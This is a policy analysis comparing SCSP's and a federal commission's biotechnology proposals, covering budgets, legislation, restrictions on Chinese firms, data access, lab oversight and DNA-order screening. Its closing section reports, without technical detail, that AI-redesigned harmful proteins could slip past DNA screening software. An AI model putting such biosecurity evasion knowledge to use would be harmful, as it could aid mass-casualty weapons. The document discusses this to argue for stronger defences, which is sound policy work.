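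According to Bergeson's summary of the commission's October 2026 paper on fertilizer, the United States leads in research on biological products that can replace some chemical fertilizer, but farmers make little use of them, partly because regulation is unclear. The commission also blamed weak domestic manufacturing and a lack of data on how well the products work, so clearer rules would solve only part of the problem.

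SCSP wanted every state to have community college courses that lead to jobs in biotechnology. The commission proposed $175 million for workforce programmes and $235 million for education. Some of the education money would fund scholarships for students who agreed to work in government for as long as they had received support.

Their immigration proposals differ more. SCSP wanted to attract and keep talented people from abroad, "including from the PRC" (China). It proposed raising the limit on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers temporarily, and creating a new visa for leading researchers nominated by universities and companies. The commission wanted new green cards, which grant permanent residence, for people "especially from allied and partner countries", along with vetting changes to stop foreign nationals from passing technology to other governments.

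SCSP's openness to Chinese scientists also made competitive sense, because scientists returning to China had contributed to the growth in its cancer trials. Those who stay in the United States do not add to that growth, although the commission's concern about technology transfer would still apply to some of them.

Both bodies wanted data-sharing agreements with allies. SCSP imagined a network of democracies in which a company could design a product in one country and grow it in another. It was also willing to work with any country on shared goals in health and climate. The commission focused more on markets. It wanted $300 million for international research, policy and supply chains. It also wanted closer contact between regulators, because a country that is slow to approve an American crop can keep it from being sold in the United States too. Farmers and traders could avoid this by keeping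 such crops separate from exports, as they already do with soybeans bred for healthier oils.

### The coordination office and the budget

The commission's first recommendation was a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, with a director appointed by the President, to coordinate the many agencies that fund, regulate or buy biotechnology. The office would cost only $32 million over five years, but much of the commission's programme depends on it. For example, the commission expected the director to advise on both grand challenges and to prevent agencies from duplicating research. SCSP did not propose an equivalent office and divided its actions among existing agencies.

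The whole programme would cost $15.142 billion over five years, or about $3 billion a year.

| Part of the commission's programme | Five-year cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National coordination | $182 million | 1.2% |
| Private sector and products | $2.640 billion | 17.4% |
| Defence | $1.412 billion | 9.3% |
| Research and data | $9.755 billion | 64.4% |
| Workforce | $633 million | 4.2% |
| Allies and partners | $520 million | 3.4% |

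The engineerability challenge accounts for a third of the total. The four data items, including cloud labs, come to $2.025 billion. The research and data part also includes $1.04 billion for safe and responsible research, so not all the money in that part would pay for new discoveries.

The commission proposes surprisingly little money for manufacturing, given its own argument. Its story about a Chinese cancer drug and its warning about munitions were both about who controls production, but its three main proposals for manufacturing plants and centres total $1.682 billion, or 11 percent of the budget. The national laboratory centres and the two grand challenges would receive four times as much. In 2022, Hodgson, Alper and Maxon asked for roughly equal amounts for research and for test facilities. The commission could reply that companies should pay for most commercial factories themselves,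 and that better methods would make every plant cheaper to run.

Sixteen of the 49 recommendations have a listed cost of zero, though some would still cost the government money. One would let companies deduct all their research spending from taxable income immediately, which would reduce tax revenue even though no agency would spend anything.

The table also omits cuts to the agencies' existing budgets and staff. The commission was still consulting sources for the report on 19 March 2025. Eight days later, the Department of Health and Human Services announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, one of the regulators the commission was relying on to bring new products to market. New programmes will achieve less if the agencies running them are shrinking, and the speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations event had a similar worry about research funding. The 2025 report proposes $150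 million for biotechnology training and expertise across the government, which would partly address the problem, but the commission meant this money to add specialists rather than replace thousands of lost staff.

### What Congress has enacted

The annual defence policy law has been the main route for the commission's proposals. President Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026) reported. The act requires the Pentagon to set up a Biotechnology Management Office and to use competitive awards to build up American biomanufacturing plants. But Congress gave the office no new funding, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

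The act did not create the $5 billion challenge either. It directed the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of a grand challenge competition as part of a wider biotechnology strategy, according to the Association of American Universities' summary, *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*.

Outside defence, Congress used its July 2025 tax law to restore the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, as the commission had recommended. Most of the other large civilian proposals were still pending in autumn 2026.

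| Proposal | SCSP, 2023 | Commission, 2025 | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome collection | All US species by 2027 | Public lands, $355 million | Bill introduced |
| Access to data | Central biobank | Web of Biological Data, $700 million | Bill introduced |
| Cloud labs | Three or four | Network, $80 million | NSF awarded $380 million |
| Main research goal | Synthetic cell | Engineerable biology, $5 billion | Pentagon to assess a competition |
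| Shared test plants | Grants, loans and institutes | National network, $800 million | Bills introduced |
| Investment fund | None | $1.065 billion | Bill introduced |
| White House office | None | $32 million | Senate committee hearing |

The commission's own count is more favourable. It said that by August 2026, 26 provisions reflecting its recommendations had become law, "either in full or in part". One recommendation can lead to several provisions, and a provision may carry out only a small part of a recommendation, so Congress had not necessarily adopted 26 of the 49 recommendations. The count includes restrictions on China as well as measures to build American capacity.

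Representative Khanna was the senior Democrat on the House armed services subcommittee that approved four of the biotechnology provisions for fiscal year 2026. In Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025), he gave one reason for the uneven progress when he said that much remained to be done on matters under other committees. Congress passes a defence policy act every year, but a bill on public lands or high school teaching has to compete for time in other committees.

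Supporters have tried to get around this by attaching civilian proposals to the next defence act. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists thirteen amendments that House members submitted, though the House has not necessarily adopted them. They include the coordination office, the investment fund and the public lands project. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the act by mid-October 2026. According to the commission's newsletter, the two committees' bills included prizes for biotechnology research and a review of military specifications that may disadvantage biological products.

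Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs endorsed five of the bills that reflect the commission's advice, including the data bills on the Web of Biological Data and AI-ready standards. Both companies build AI models for biology, so they have relevant expertise but would also benefit from better public data.

The House-passed farm bill and a Senate draft would both create a biotechnology policy office in the Department of Agriculture, and the Senate draft would provide it with $1 million a year, according to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 08.06.26* (2026).

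The proposal for a White House office has moved slowly, even though the commission put it first. The Senate health committee held a hearing on the bill on 19 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025*). In September, Senator Young was still calling for a biotechnology leader who "has the president's ear" (Maddox, 2026, *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*). Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them after the commission's planned closure.

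## Restricting China and preventing misuse

SCSP and the commission both group two aims under security. One is to deny China an advantage by limiting what its companies can buy, sell and learn. The other is to prevent accidents and attacks, whoever might cause them. These aims can conflict because trade restrictions shut Chinese companies out, while safety rules for companies that make DNA work better if Chinese companies follow them too.

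### The tools for limiting China

SCSP focused on BGI, a genomics company in Shenzhen that also controls MGI Tech, a maker of DNA sequencing machines. SCSP was concerned that BGI must obey China's national security laws, whatever it promises the people whose genomes it sequences. Tang (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* that BGI has long said it is privately owned and has no access to Americans' genetic data.

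SCSP wanted US institutions, starting with the federal government, to stop awarding contracts to BGI or forming partnerships with it. It also wanted more of BGI's units on the Commerce Department's Entity List, since American companies need a licence to export to a firm on that list. By March 2023 the department had listed five of BGI's more than 200 units.

SCSP wanted the White House to lead a study of the costs and benefits of broader limits across the whole field before the government set them. It said nobody had done this thoroughly enough. The government could adopt "common sense guardrails" without waiting for the results. This exception was wide, because SCSP's examples included its earlier proposals on investment screening and research security, which such a study would also need to assess.

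The commission went further and aimed its proposals at whole classes of companies and transactions:

- **Procurement:** Companies that work with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies or the health department could not use Chinese biotechnology suppliers that the government considers a security threat.
- **Outbound investment:** Americans would have to notify the Treasury when they invested in certain kinds of Chinese biotechnology. After a year, the Treasury would report what it had learned, to help Congress decide whether to block some investments.
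- **Inbound investment:** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of US companies for security risks, would cover more kinds of deals.
- **Disclosure:** Public companies making critical technologies would report each year if they relied on a single supplier in a country of concern.
- **Export controls:** The Commerce Department would consider banning sales of certain advanced equipment to anyone in China. Most current controls depend on who the buyer is and what the buyer plans to do, and buyers can lie or resell.

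The commission was most cautious about export controls. They work best when a few countries make something that others cannot easily copy, such as the machines that make advanced chips. Much of the value in biotechnology lies in people, data and know-how, which are harder to stop at a border.

### Complete Genomics and WuXi AppTec

BGI agreed in 2012 to buy Complete Genomics, a Californian company whose gene-mapping technology SCSP described as the fastest and most cost-effective in the world, and completed the purchase in 2013. The US government reviewed the sale and allowed it despite security concerns. Both SCSP and the Commission regard the deal as one reason for BGI's later strength.

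Most of the proposed tools would not have stopped the takeover. A procurement ban does not prevent a takeover, and export controls are of little use once the buyer owns the technology. CFIUS already had jurisdiction over the deal. The commission's plan to extend that jurisdiction to joint ventures and new facilities would help in other cases. In 2022, for example, CFIUS decided that it could not review a Chinese company's purchase of 370 acres near an Air Force base in North Dakota.

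The most relevant proposal would require CFIUS to consider whether a deal gives a foreign country control of an important market or supply chain. Even with that rule, officials in 2012 would have had to foresee how important sequencing would become. Complete Genomics was also losing money and looking for a buyer, so blocking the sale might not have saved the technology for the United States unless someone else had paid for it.

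WuXi AppTec raises a different problem, because American companies depend on it as a supplier. It develops and manufactures drugs for other companies, and had 38,000 employees and almost $6 billion in revenue in 2023. Its products include ingredients for medicines that treat leukaemia, obesity and HIV. The commission alleged that WuXi AppTec had passed American intellectual property to the Chinese government, but noted the company's reputation for solving the hardest manufacturing problems in as little as a week. SCSP named the WuXi companies only in an endnote, as firms that might need limits similar to BGI's.

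The 2024 industry survey on reliance on Chinese contractors grouped WuXi AppTec with its competitors, so it does not show how many American drugmakers rely on WuXi alone. Disclosure would help establish that number. A procurement ban would then give companies a reason to switch, but it would not create another supplier.

The commission argued that investment and supply-chain limits could be broader than export controls because they "pose fewer downside risks to domestic industry". That claim is doubtful for WuXi, since American drugmakers would bear much of the cost of replacing it.

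### What became law

The main restriction to become law is the BIOSECURE Act, which Congress included in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. It bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and stops contractors and grant recipients from using those companies for federally funded work. The commission endorsed a similar ban in 2025 but did not originate the idea, which Congress had been considering since well before then.

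An earlier version named BGI and WuXi AppTec, but Congress did not pass it. The final version names no companies but gives the White House budget office until December 2026 to publish a list. It also covers companies that the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies, which already include BGI and MGI Tech.

The Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, which also made it a company of concern under the BIOSECURE Act, according to Serebrov's *Wuxi Apptec insists it's 'not a Chinese military company'*. The company called the decision "mistaken and baseless". It sued, calling the designation "the product of political pressure", CNA reported in *US judge blocks Pentagon from listing WuXi as Chinese military-linked firm* (2026).

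On 7 August a federal judge blocked the designation, ruling that the government lacked sufficient evidence, according to Dunya News' *Judge blocks US decision to add WuXi to list of firms* (2026). In November the Pentagon removed the company from the list. The ruling was preliminary, and the judge said the Pentagon could list WuXi again if it explained its evidence accurately, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). The case did not settle whether WuXi has military ties, but it exposed a weakness in the law's design. Because one designation automatically triggers another restriction, a poorly supported Pentagon decision can affect medical research across the government.

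The United States took a stronger measure against BGI under a different law, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, barring imports from BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech from 29 October 2026. The Department of Homeland Security alleged that the companies obtained materials from Xinjiang or worked with its government to recruit or transfer forced labour, and also cited their support for genetic testing there. Tang reported that BGI denied any involvement in forced labour and that China promised to protect its interests.

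The import ban affects private laboratories as well as federal ones, so it is broader than the federal contracting ban that SCSP had put first. But its legal basis is forced labour, whereas SCSP had been worried about the risk to Americans' genetic data.

In October 2026 the Treasury also proposed restricting American investment in biotechnology, AI and supercomputing in countries such as China. The commission had complained in 2025 that the existing rules on outbound investment didn't cover biotechnology.

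### The cost to research and patients

The main objection to these limits is that they could hurt the people they are meant to protect. American companies use Chinese contractors because they are fast and cheap, and replacing them may make trials longer and medicines more expensive. American companies also license many promising drugs from China. The commission accepted some of the added expense, writing that the United States should stop treating Chinese state-run companies as ordinary competitors "even if it means using more expensive alternatives".

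The commission replied that dependence on China also endangers patients. The United States gets 70 percent of its acetaminophen, a common painkiller, from China, and the commission said Chinese suppliers had disrupted deliveries during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also wanted companies to have time to end long-term contracts and find suppliers in the United States or allied countries. A ban on certain suppliers does not have to stop American companies from licensing Chinese drugs.

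This reply is convincing only if replacements for Chinese suppliers are ready in time. The commission itself estimated that a commercial biomanufacturing plant could cost up to $2 billion and take up to five years to get ready. If the government cuts off Chinese suppliers before new plants open, it could cause the kind of shortage it is trying to prevent.

When the Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec in June 2026, analysts expected multinational drugmakers' growing cooperation with Chinese companies to continue, according to *Chinese pharmaceutical firms' cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* (Zhang, 2026). In July, *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (Li, 2026) described licensing deals out of China as being at a record level. This suggests that the early restrictions had done little to damage the trade or to reduce American dependence.

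### Whether biological data should be open

The two bodies seem to disagree most directly about data. SCSP wanted its library of genomes to be open, partly to keep rivals from gaining a "closed-source data advantage" by hoarding the same information. The commission wanted to stop China from obtaining "bulk and sensitive" American biological data, and complained that China used the world's public data while closing off its own.

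Separating human from non-human data removes much of the conflict. SCSP's open library would cover only non-human life, and its proposed collection of human genomes would have strong privacy protections. The commission defined sensitive data as data that could identify a person or group. It noted that most data on plants, animals and microbes are already in open databases, and wanted safeguards to match the data's sensitivity. Under both plans, a researcher in Shanghai could study the genome of an American salamander but could not download American patients' records.

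The commission said that farm yields and manufacturing conditions might need protection as commercial secrets, even though they are not human data. The line between human and non-human data can also move. Scientists once thought data on gut microbes were harmless, but later found that the data could identify the person the microbes came from.

SCSP's argument also has a gap, because if the United States publishes its data and China does not, Chinese researchers will have both collections and Americans will have only their own. But an open library can stop a rival from monopolizing the same information. Restricting non-human data would slow American researchers too, and Chinese scientists could sequence many of the same species themselves, so openness is the better default for most non-human data.

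The US already had legal limits on human data when the commission reported. A 2024 executive order restricted bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to countries of concern, and Congress banned certain sales by data brokers the same year. The commission mainly wanted Congress to check that these rules worked and to add powers if necessary. Since rules on sales do not stop hackers, it also wanted the Department of Homeland Security to protect biological data as critical infrastructure.

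### Outbreaks, laboratories and DNA orders

SCSP's largest proposal for the second aim, preventing or containing harm from any source, was a national "Medshield". The Pentagon would run a round-the-clock command centre, modelled on North American missile defence, to prepare for and respond to medical emergencies. It would bring together early warning, rapid vaccines and treatments, faster trials and emergency manufacturing. SCSP wanted a permanent system with one accountable leader so that the government would not have to improvise a new programme in every crisis.

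The Pentagon has experience running large systems around the clock, but an outbreak also tests hospitals, local health departments and public trust, which the Pentagon does not control. SCSP acknowledged that any emergency response depends on the quality of ordinary medical care. Military leadership could also make other countries less willing to share samples and data. SCSP partly avoided this problem by suggesting that a civilian agency, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, could coordinate its separate global warning network.

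The commission reasoned that dangerous diseases exist with or without biotechnology, so it left general biodefence to others, including the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which studies the full range of biological threats. This kept the commission's work focused, but its 2025 report is therefore not a complete plan for a pandemic or biological attack.

The commission's main proposal on misuse, recommendation 4.4a, concerned how the government oversees research. Several agencies may inspect the same laboratory on different schedules and ask the same questions, while some risks fall to no agency. The commission suggested creating a single body, probably in the Department of Commerce, to license high-containment laboratories, fund safety research, and run a system that lets people report problems without being blamed.

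The choice of Commerce is questionable. The commission liked the department's culture of promoting innovation, but a body that promotes an industry may be reluctant to restrain it. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The commission's better argument for a new body is that existing agencies often treat biosafety as peripheral to their work.

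Both bodies wanted stronger screening of orders to companies that make DNA from sequences customers send them. Screening means checking the order for hazardous sequences and checking who the customer is. As of February 2025, US screening standards were voluntary. The government had taken 13 years to update its guidance, and the commission said the resulting framework covered only federal research.

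SCSP wanted industry and government to build security into the equipment so that a machine would not print dangerous DNA without authorization. These controls matter more as laboratories buy desktop machines and no longer have to send every order to a company. The commission emphasized enforcement more, which its new body would handle. The proposals complement each other, since built-in screening is of limited use if manufacturers can leave it out.

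The two security aims conflict most clearly over screening. BGI belonged to an international group of DNA makers that follow a common screening protocol. SCSP reasonably wanted someone to examine whether BGI's involvement weakened the protocol. But expelling Chinese companies could leave them outside the shared rules, and a customer refused by an American company might then try one of them.

### Military uses

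The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and later led negotiations for the treaty that bans them. The State Department believes Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, and some Chinese research may also violate the treaty, in its view. The commission supported the ban but said it no longer covered all the ways biotechnology could cause harm.

It therefore wanted the Pentagon to consult scientists, companies and the public, and then write ethical principles for its own use of biotechnology. These would cover informed consent, whether a treatment is reversible, changes soldiers could pass on to their children, and effects on the environment. The model was a set of five principles for military AI written by a Pentagon advisory board.

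The reversibility test is useful because military enhancements vary widely. The Air Force is studying gut microbes, hoping to develop probiotics that reduce stress and improve alertness. A soldier can stop taking a probiotic but cannot easily undo a genetic change. Consent is harder to guarantee, since soldiers may fear that refusing will damage their careers. The commission listed these questions but left the Pentagon to answer them. SCSP's 2023 plan addressed ethical standards mainly through international standards bodies and did not propose rules for American soldiers.

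### AI and biological misuse

SCSP published its plan five months after the release of ChatGPT, and treated AI mainly as a tool for biosecurity. For example, it suggested that models that predict what a molecule does could improve the list of hazardous sequences. It did not propose testing whether AI systems could help an attacker.

The commission, which had two more years to consider the problem, warned that AI could help adversaries misuse biology and that rules based on lists of known organisms would fall behind AI-powered protein design. The body it proposed would fund machine-learning tools to assess unfamiliar sequences. But recommendation 4.4a would not require companies to test general-purpose AI models for dangerous biological capabilities before releasing them.

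That omission soon looked more serious. In May 2025, six weeks after the commission's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a biological or other mass-casualty weapon. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could evade the software used to screen DNA orders, although updated software caught most of them.

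The Microsoft result supports the case for better screening, which both bodies want, and especially for tools that go beyond fixed lists, which the commission wants to fund. Screening only partly addresses the risk behind Anthropic's decision, because a chatbot may also help with planning and laboratory work. General-purpose models have become much more capable since then, but neither body's main proposals specify what developers should test or when they should withhold a model.
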